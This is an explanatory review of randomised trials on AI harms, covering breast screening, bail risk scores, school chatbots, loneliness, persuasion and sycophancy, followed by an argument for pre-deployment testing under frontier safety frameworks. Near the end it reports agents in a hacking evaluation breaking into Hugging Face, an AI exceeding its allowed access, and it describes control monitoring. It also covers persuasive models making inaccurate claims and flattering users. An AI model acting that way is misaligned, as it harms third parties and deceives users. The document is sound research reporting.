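For the AI group, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women that radiologists found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would have surfaced later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have made the woman ill. Finding those is called overdiagnosis, and it does harm because the woman is treated needlessly. The expert panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Comparing the two groups at their next screening would help to settle the matter, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left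 to find if the AI had mostly found cancers early.

A satisfaction survey could not have answered these questions. The women noticed nothing different, because the AI was used only after they had gone home. The radiologists would probably have welcomed 44% less reading whether or not they were missing more tumours.

The trial's published outcomes concern the women and the workload. They don't show whether AI support reduces deaths from breast cancer, which would take much longer to find out, or whether radiologists who work with the software for ten years get worse at reading mammograms without it. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports a Norwegian comparison of versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same archive of mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that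 screening had found, up from 87.1%, while both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. These results are reassuring about the update, but they come from running software on old images and don't show how radiologists would behave with the new scores.

An earlier safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, which was enough to show that detection had not declined, but not that it had improved. When the interval results came out in January 2026, many Swedish regions had already begun to adopt AI-supported screening based on the earlier analyses of detection and workload. Those analyses could not show what the radiologists had missed.

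### Risk scores for judges in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official called a commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the person can go free on a signature bond, which costs nothing up front, or must deposit cash bail. The county was worried about racial disparities and wanted to try the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. The formula uses nine facts about the person's age, current charges and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and to flag a high risk of violence. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the commissioner may ignore. This is AI only in a broad sense, but testing a language model would pose the same difficulty.

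Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and the county's criminal justice council ran the trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers saw the scores in a randomly chosen half of hearings. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the scores changed decisions modestly. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the scores, compared with 58% otherwise. Yet 28% of people whose scores were shown went on to face a new criminal charge or similar, compared with 27% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Showing the scores also had no significant effect on missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

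Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The formula may have been bad at telling risky people from safe ones, since people with high scores for missing court dates missed only slightly more of them. Bail may also make little difference: by their estimate, only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, no formula, good or bad, could have done much to change how often people misbehaved, and the finding that the scores caused no harm is weaker evidence of their safety than it first appears.

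It is harder to find out whether the scores made the decisions more accurate. A mistaken release is visible if the defendant goes on to commit a crime, but when a judge demands bail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have behaved well without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) presents a way around it that depends on the lottery.

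Suppose 1,000 arrested people come before a judge who doesn't have the scores, and another 1,000 come before a judge who does (the numbers are invented).

| What happened | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Released and offended again | 190 | 185 |
| Released and stayed out of trouble | 560 | 540 |
| Had to post bail | 250 | 275 |

The scores look helpful, because five fewer people were released by mistake. But chance formed the two groups, so about the same number of people in each would have stayed out of trouble if the judge had released them. With the scores, 20 fewer of those people went free, which means that about 20 more of them must have faced bail needlessly. Nobody can say which 20 they were, or how many needless bails there were in total, but the change in the number of mistakes is

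(185 − 190) + (560 − 540) = +15

so the scores made the judge less accurate. Whether they were worth having still depends on values. They would suit only somebody who thinks that one mistaken release is more than four times as bad as one needless bail. In general, if a needless bail is ℓ times as bad as a mistaken release, the change in total harm is

change in mistaken releases − ℓ × change in correct releases

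and officials can argue openly about ℓ.

Besides random assignment, the method assumes that the scores affect the arrested person only through the judge's decision, so the judge must not mention them in court. It also assumes that seeing the scores in one case does not change how the judge decides the next one. Such a change would be a spillover, an effect of the treatment on people who were not assigned to it. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make the second assumption more plausible.

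Interim data on 1,891 cases showed no significant change in the judge's accuracy. The judge disagreed with the formula in about 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in about 25% after seeing it. When they disagreed, the formula's recommendation was usually harsher.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the formula had made the decisions alone, although no court had used it that way. The formula's recommendation exists for every case. When it recommended release, the outcome is on record if the judge released the person but unknown if the judge demanded bail, so they calculated the best and worst possible cases. Even with this uncertainty, the formula alone would have imposed significantly more needless bail than the judge did, especially on non-white people, although race is not one of its inputs. For violent crime, the judge was the better choice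 even for someone who considers needless bail only 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. Llama 3 is far behind the models of late 2026, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The method is more important than the result, because researchers can test any new model on the old cases without letting it affect anyone's case. However, the best-case and worst-case estimates will be far apart if the model would release many people from whom the judge demanded bail.

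Asking the commissioners whether they liked the scores would have revealed none of this. The trial measured a fairly broad range of outcomes, but all of them concerned the courts and the jail. A person who spends a week in jail because they cannot pay $500 may lose a job or a flat, and the trial would not have recorded either loss. The results also come from one county. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that aids of this kind have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers still know too little about how different judges respond to them.

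The county extended the scores to all eligible cases before it had the trial's final results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo from December 2019, announced that commissioners would get the scores in all these cases from 3 January 2020. The final results came four years later, and as far as anyone can tell, the tool the county used in the meantime made no difference.

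### Chatbots in Turkish high schools

Trials in schools give quicker answers, because pupils can take a test the same term. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, run mostly by University of Pennsylvania researchers, not officials. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils aged roughly 14 to 17, in about fifty classrooms, each had four 90-minute maths sessions. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version set up to give hints and withhold the answer, and the rest without AI. Everyone then took a test without any help.

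KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports the results, compared with the pupils who had no AI.

| Version | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% more | No difference |

If pupils who practised alone averaged 40 marks out of 100 on the test, those who had used the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 33. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the study, attributes the lower marks to pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch", asking it for the answers and so never learning to find them.

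A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that even the ordinary chatbot was helping its pupils learn. A school that asked the pupils might have concluded the same, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they were learning. The results for the tutoring version show that the harm depends on the product's design, which suggests something regulators could require. However, pupils who used that version learned no more than those who had worked alone, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems.

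These pupils will have AI all their working lives, so it is fair to ask why they should be judged by a test without it. Bastani and colleagues reply that AI makes mistakes and its users must be able to check them. That argument was stronger for the GPT-4 of 2023 than for current models, which rarely make mistakes in school maths. But someone who can't do the maths also can't tell whether they have asked the AI the right question.

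The trial lasted four sessions, so it can't show whether pupils would have fallen further behind over a year or noticed the problem and changed their habits. Marks also don't show whether pupils stopped asking their teacher or each other for help.

### Tutoring trials in 2026

In November 2026, the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies of generative AI in education that can support causal conclusions, up from 20 in March. But many experiments in this field are small and short. Chung and colleagues reviewed 44 earlier studies of ChatGPT's effect on learning and found that about 70% had lasted eight weeks or less. The typical group had about 36 students.

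The strongest 2026 trial with a government partner took place in Taipei. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with the Taipei City Government on a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools. The city recruited the schools, launched the programme and endorsed a certificate that students could use in college applications. The researchers, two of whom had also led the Turkish study, built the software and registered their plan in advance.

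Every student had a chatbot that avoided giving answers until they had made a real effort. Half of the students were randomly assigned a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm used the number of serious attempts at a problem and the quality of the conversation with the chatbot to estimate how much each student knew and how fast they were learning. Asking what a variable meant, for example, gave the algorithm different information from just demanding the solution. The algorithm then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the one it predicted would teach the student the most, set the first problem in that sequence, and repeated the process.

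In June 2025 the students sat a written exam in person, without AI, and outside graders marked it. Those given the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Chung and colleagues equate this with six to nine months of schooling "by some estimates", which makes the gain sound larger. The gain required no extra teaching time and seems to have come from students engaging more with the practice.

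This is a careful trial, with two limits that matter for judging harm. First, the analysis covers only 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. Those left out include students who dropped out or whom the researchers suspected of cheating, and they may be the ones the course served worst, although similar numbers left each group. More importantly, both groups had the chatbot, so the trial shows which of two AI tutors is better but not whether either is better than having no AI tutor. If the chatbot made both groups equally worse at programming on their own, the comparison would not show it.

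A 2026 trial in England did have a group without the tool being tested, an AI lesson planner called Aila. Oak National Academy, a public body that provides lesson materials, offers Aila to teachers. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity, commissioned the trial, and the National Foundation for Educational Research ran it with 464 primary teachers in 108 schools. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, teachers with Aila spent two and a half hours a week on planning, compared with three hours and 19 minutes for the others. The others could use different AI tools, so the saving is relative to ordinary practice in 2025 rather than to planning without AI.

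Aila's saving of 49 minutes a week is more believable than Copilot's 26 minutes a day because the two groups in the Aila trial were formed at random. Teachers used Aila less and less over the trial's ten weeks, and fewer than one in five thought it had meaningfully influenced their teaching. The time saving doesn't show whether the lessons were any better for the children.

Recent results are mixed. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies of AI tutors. In one, a little practice with AI may have helped struggling middle-school pupils with maths. In the other, an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades.

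Measuring what students can do by themselves is also getting harder, since they can use AI during the test as well. If the Turkish pupils had taken their final test at home, those with the ordinary chatbot might well have scored highest. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) required procedures that verifiably kept AI out of the exam, and did not accept an honour code or a ban in the syllabus as sufficient. It excluded ten classes from the analysis of learning because they lacked such procedures.

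AI products also change faster than trials finish. One response is to run many small trials. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes "micro-RCTs", small randomised trials that teachers ran themselves, of a tutoring platform for the science exams that English pupils take at 16. Pupils who used the platform wrote better extended answers soon afterwards than pupils who revised as usual. The researchers call this result preliminary, because some pupils dropped out and the follow-up was short, and they propose repeating such trials as the software changes. Repeated trials would catch an update that suddenly made a tutor worse, but not a harm that builds up over years. Detecting that requires keeping the same pupils in the same groups over that time, which is possible in principle. The trial in *One Click Away* ran for two years and gave randomly chosen pupils in 18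 Tennessee middle schools an AI tutor called Khanmigo during their daily remedial maths sessions.

Keeping a control group that long can be difficult. In the trial across 19 universities, instructors in the control group had to wait at least one term before using AI in their course. After that they could adopt it, do without it, or enter another lottery, and all of them adopted it.

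## Randomised trials of chatbots' effects on wellbeing and beliefs

Keeping a control group is even harder when the product is a general-purpose chatbot, because anyone can open one on a phone. People fear that chatbots will make users lonelier, make them dependent, or talk them into political views, and these harms are less tangible than a missed tumour or a failed maths test. Researchers have still tested for all three in randomised trials, and a British government body has run several of the largest.

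### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early trial by MIT and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 people to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, combining three ways of chatting with three kinds of topic. People either typed, spoke to a businesslike voice or spoke to a warmer, more expressive one. They talked about whatever they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal one such as the history of technology.

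Questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), contact with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it, while problematic use is compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life.

| Outcome | Businesslike voice, compared with text | Expressive voice, compared with text | People who chatted longer each day |
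|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.04 lower | 0.03 lower | Lonelier |
| Contact with people | No significant difference | No significant difference | Less contact |
| Emotional dependence | 0.07 lower | 0.11 lower | More dependent |
| Problematic use | 0.03 lower | 0.04 lower | More problematic use |

The last column shows the most alarming result, but it is only a correlation, because nobody assigned people to chat for longer. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. Someone whose marriage breaks up in the second week may become lonelier and also chat more, even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this does not account for events during the study, and they acknowledge that they cannot establish causation.

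Even the comparisons between voice and text are partly biased, and the differences are tiny. Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, but the voices themselves made people talk for longer. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares an unusually keen text user with an ordinary voice user, which brings back some of the selection bias that random assignment had removed.

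The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier. Loneliness and contact with people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this. They didn't measure dependence until participants had used the chatbot for a week, so the starting level included any dependence that developed during that week.

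### Political persuasion experiments by the UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, studies the risks of advanced AI and runs experiments with paid volunteers, usually together with universities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

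The average conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion about three points more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The most persuasive instruction told the models to give people plenty of facts and evidence, but it also made their claims less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the checkable claims made by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims.

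Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether talking to a chatbot led people to act, since a change of opinion matters less if nobody acts on it. They invited 14,779 people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, which meant going to another website and entering a name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

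The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, the fact-heavy strategy produced the fewest signatures of the eight tested. The two experiments compared only 15 and 8 versions of the AI respectively, too few to rule out a moderate correlation between changing opinions and getting signatures. Still, a regulator who measured only opinions could easily focus on the wrong model.

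*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and it was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. If that result holds elsewhere, limiting the speed and length of AI messages would be a practical safeguard, which a further trial could test.

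Talking to an AI does not always affect people's donations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ across the groups. An adviser may have less effect than a fundraiser because it isn't trying to get a donation. Either way, the result is a reason not to measure an AI's influence by how convincing people say it is.

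### Following a chatbot's personal advice

The Institute has also studied AI as a personal adviser. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most talked about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked about hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who were asked about advice from their chat about hobbies, a difference of 16 percentage points. Among the people who had discussed a problem, the share was 77.7% when the model had personal details about them and 73.6% when it didn't. All these figures are self-reported.

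People seemed willing to follow the chatbot's advice even on serious matters. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what it suggested.

Talking about a problem slightly lowered wellbeing immediately afterwards, compared with talking about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was close to zero. Luettgau and colleagues also looked for individuals who got worse, since an average could hide them. About 6–8% of participants developed notably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, at similar rates in every group.

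In the trial, a second AI program checked each message and replaced harmful ones before anyone saw them. Without that filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have received at least one potentially harmful message. Filtering was the right way to treat volunteers, but it means the trial can't show what happens when people follow the advice most likely to hurt them. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it shows only that advice was no better or worse for wellbeing than a chat about hobbies.

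### Attachment to relationship-seeking AI

Some chatbots joke, claim to have feelings and take an interest in the user's life. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether such behaviour makes people attached to AI. They used Llama 3.1, an open model whose internal workings researchers can alter. First they found a pattern in the model's internal numbers, called a steering vector, that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They then added a multiple of that vector while the model wrote its replies:

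new internal state = ordinary internal state + λ × steering vector

The model is effusive when λ is +1 and cold and formal when it is −1. Controlling the model's manner through λ let the researchers vary the dose, much as in a drug trial, and made that manner hard for users to override.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots with one of five levels of warmth. Participants talked to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their own lives or about politics. On 100-point scales, warm models left people about six points sadder when conversations ended than cold models did, and about six points keener to seek AI companionship in future. People found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth.

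These effects peaked at a moderately warm dose of 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so ordinary products were already fairly close to the peak.

For a quarter of the participants, roughly, sadness at parting grew while their liking for the AI fell. Kirk and colleagues regard this as an early sign of dependency, and they express the added risk as a number needed to harm:

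number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with warm AI − risk with cold AI)

There was about one extra case for every 23 people, or about four per 100. For warm AI and personal conversations together, there was about one for every 11. These cases are patterns in questionnaire answers, not diagnoses of addiction. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and sadness about an ending is not necessarily unhealthy.

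Warm AI had no detectable effect on emotional health after four weeks (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This is fairly strong evidence against a large average effect over that period, good or bad. People who talked about their own lives had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues compared the people in the main trial with another 1,506 who had talked to the AI only once. Those who discussed their own lives for a month had about the same wellbeing as this group, while those who discussed politics had higher wellbeing. The gap between the personal and political groups may therefore reflect a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from emotional conversations. The comparison with the one-conversation group is weaker than the others because the researchers did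 not assign people to the two studies at random. The main trial ended after four weeks, so it can't show how long the attachment lasted.

### Flattery and withdrawal

Two trials from 2026 come closer to measuring changes in people's social lives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, one of whom works at the AI Security Institute, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no assigned chatbot.

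People with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They did not spend less time with others, but they became almost as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends or family. The comparison isolates the effect of flattery, which developers can change. It does not show whether having a chatbot is worse than not having one. The group with no assigned chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so it couldn't serve as a comparison for outcomes the researchers tracked weekly.

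The researchers chose dilemmas in which agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use. On the other hand, the chatbot retained nothing between conversations. Commercial chatbots increasingly store information about their users, which could make flattery more effective.

Because people without AI are scarce, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had users give it up in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and assigned them by lottery to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers also checked for new ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

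Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. This group also saw more people in person. Some described asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Most of the group had not been using AI for company, but relying on it for small questions may still have given them fewer reasons to talk to other people.

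Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. This may not be a lasting effect of a short break, because people in that group reported that they were still using AI less. However, among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, there was no significant difference in use.

The result is not very reliable. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and those who expected a break to do them good may have answered accordingly. The control group's single day without AI was meant to reduce this problem, but can't have removed it. The two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the others, and the extra money might have helped their social lives. About 14% of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26% of the control group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts, but the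 adjustment works only if the information they had about participants explains why some left.

The trial found no significant change in people's emotional state or general wellbeing. It measured the effect of stopping AI use, which may differ from the effect of starting. Someone who gives up AI after two years doesn't necessarily return to the social life they had before.

### Vulnerable users and ordinary life

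Short trials of paid volunteers could understate or exaggerate the harm from chatbots, and which is more likely depends on the type of harm. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, far less than someone who spends every evening with an AI companion, so a trial may understate the effects on loneliness and dependence. It may exaggerate political persuasion, because few people outside a trial would spend nine minutes discussing policy with a chatbot meant to change their minds.

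These trials include few vulnerable people because the more a chatbot might harm someone, the harder it is to ethically justify assigning that person to use it. Luettgau and colleagues warn that one short conversation with a member of the general public reveals little about long-term use by someone in distress. A trial of this size could also miss severe mental-health crises that affect only a few users.

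The evidence gap is widest for minors. There seems to be no published randomised trial of companion chatbots with minors, although about 12% of American teenagers already turn to chatbots for personal support, according to a survey that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. The review *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cautions that findings on young adults do not automatically apply to adolescents, who may be more sensitive because they are still developing.

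The limited evidence on teenagers comes mostly from surveys and their own accounts. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of AI companions. Users described comfort and a chance to rehearse relationships, but also dependence and trouble at school. Some felt guilt or grief over a companion they knew was artificial. People who post about a problem are not typical users, so the posts can't show how common these experiences are or whether the AI caused them, but they can help researchers decide what a trial should measure. The Turkish maths trial showed that researchers can randomly assign chatbots to minors in a school. A trial that asked teenagers to stop using a companion for a fortnight would be easier to justify than one that gave them a companion.

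Observational studies of committed adult users suggest harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, through less contact with people, but unhappy people may also be more likely to keep a companion. Results are less worrying when researchers assign people to use one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. However, the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may respond differently.

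*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) is a one-year follow-up of people from an experiment in which 89 participants used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations for five weeks. It examines which of these people developed problematic use, which is useful for identifying those at risk but does not test whether the five weeks of chatbot use caused it.

The trials offer mixed evidence on whether vulnerable people are harmed more. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that flattery had a greater effect on people with weak social ties. In the withdrawal trial, heavy daily users benefited no more than lighter ones, but people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer benefited more. The trial did not randomise when people joined, so this could reflect either harm that builds up over time or differences between early adopters and later users.

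The opposite complaint is most convincing for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in the 2025 study that people would hold such demanding conversations outside a survey. If only 5% of voters did so, and each moved by ten points, the average shift among all voters would be

0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points

and about 0.2 points a month later, if the effect faded as it did in the study. Opponents could use the same technology and cancel some of that. A small shift could still decide a close vote, and the trials leave open what repeated conversations would do to public debate as a whole.

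There is some evidence against this complaint too. People in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, so a company or government that controlled a popular one would not need to pay anybody to start a conversation. The persuasion trials are best read as measuring what a chatbot could do if its operator told it to persuade, rather than what chatbots usually do now.

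The appeal of Kirk and colleagues' warm models faded, which suggests that people might also leave a companion once its novelty wears off. But the same participants became keener on AI companionship. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions of their chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and found it easy to talk to.

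Withdrawal trials can study people who already choose to use AI, at their usual level of use, but they miss those who would refuse to stop. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who would turn down even $400 may be the most important to study. Larger payments would recruit some of those who refuse $40, and recording how many still refused would at least show how large the missing group is.

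## The case for deciding releases on tests made before deployment

Field experiments, such as lending a chatbot to a school for a term or paying people to stop using one, are a sensible way to study harms that a society can notice and correct. Governments fear more serious harms from frontier systems, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. These systems might help somebody make a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks, or operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Many people who work on these risks think field experiments are the wrong evidence about them. They want developers to base release decisions on pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model's capabilities and behaviour before the public can use it.

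### Harms to rule out in advance

A field experiment detects a harm by letting it happen to people. This was acceptable in the Swedish breast-screening trial, where the researchers could say beforehand how large a rise in interval cancers they would tolerate, but nobody could set such a limit for epidemics. Stopping the experiment may not help either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, points out that a company can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, once it has published them.

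The people most likely to cause such harm are also missing from trials. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them want to make a weapon. A trial that drew 20,000 users at random would on average include

20,000 × 10 / 100,000,000 = 0.002

of those ten, or one person in every 500 trials. That person would probably refuse to let researchers read the conversations anyway. The other participants might learn more and feel happier, so the average result would look excellent. Testers can instead form a "red team", which plays the part of an attacker and searches for ways to misuse the model.

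Loss of control can begin before release and without a hostile user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attack lasting several days. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI (2026) stated that the unreleased model involved was an internal prototype it never intended to release.

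Neither a trial among the public nor a test just before release could have given warning of that attack. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The case for testing before deployment therefore also supports testing during training and treating the tests themselves as dangerous.

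Policymakers rarely have conclusive evidence when they must decide. If they act too early, they may impose useless or even harmful rules, and if they wait for proof, they may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". It resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but the two possible mistakes are far from equal when the harm is very large. Let p be the chance that releasing a system now causes a harm that a delay would have prevented, L the loss if that happens, and C the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if

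p × L > C

For a mediocre AI tutor, the loss from releasing it might be twice the loss from waiting, so p would have to exceed 50% to justify waiting. A ministry could reasonably release the tutor to some schools and measure what happens. If the loss from release would be 10,000 times the loss from waiting, p need only exceed 0.01%, and a worrying laboratory result is reason enough to wait.

This is the best argument for relying on early tests, but a developer who applied the rule strictly might never release anything, because no existing test can show that a catastrophic risk is below 0.01%. Developers' safety frameworks typically avoid the problem by setting no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike the rules in aviation and nuclear power.

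### How a test result becomes a condition of release

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these frameworks rely on "if-then commitments". The developer identifies how a model could cause severe harm and sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help with a weapon. It then tests the model. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer must apply safeguards it specified in advance and assess the remaining risk before release.

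The frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared in early 2026 attach different consequences to a bad result.

| Developer | Result of the assessment | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" capability | Security controls and safeguards |
| OpenAI | "Critical" capability | No further development until safeguards meet a stricter standard |
| Meta | "High" risk | No release |
| Meta | "Critical" risk | No further development |
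| Amazon | Critical capability threshold reached | No public release without suitable safeguards |
| Naver | High risk | No deployment |

Testing before deployment lets a developer act on a risk it is unsure about, without waiting for someone to attempt misuse. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

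Something similar happened in August 2026 with Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Preliminary tests could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to this result and to the July break-in. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity that triggered it. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used by the activity it monitors.

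The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI sets similar conditions. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks must write a safety framework before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. METR (2025) explains that under such a framework, the company compares the risk it has measured with set tiers, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and proceeds only if it considers the risk acceptable. Companies must also go through this process before a significant update, according to Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology policy.

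Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send the AI Office a report on a model, its risks and its safeguards before putting the model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. Independent evaluators must also test the model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies and for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But the developer still decides whether a risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to check that decision before release.

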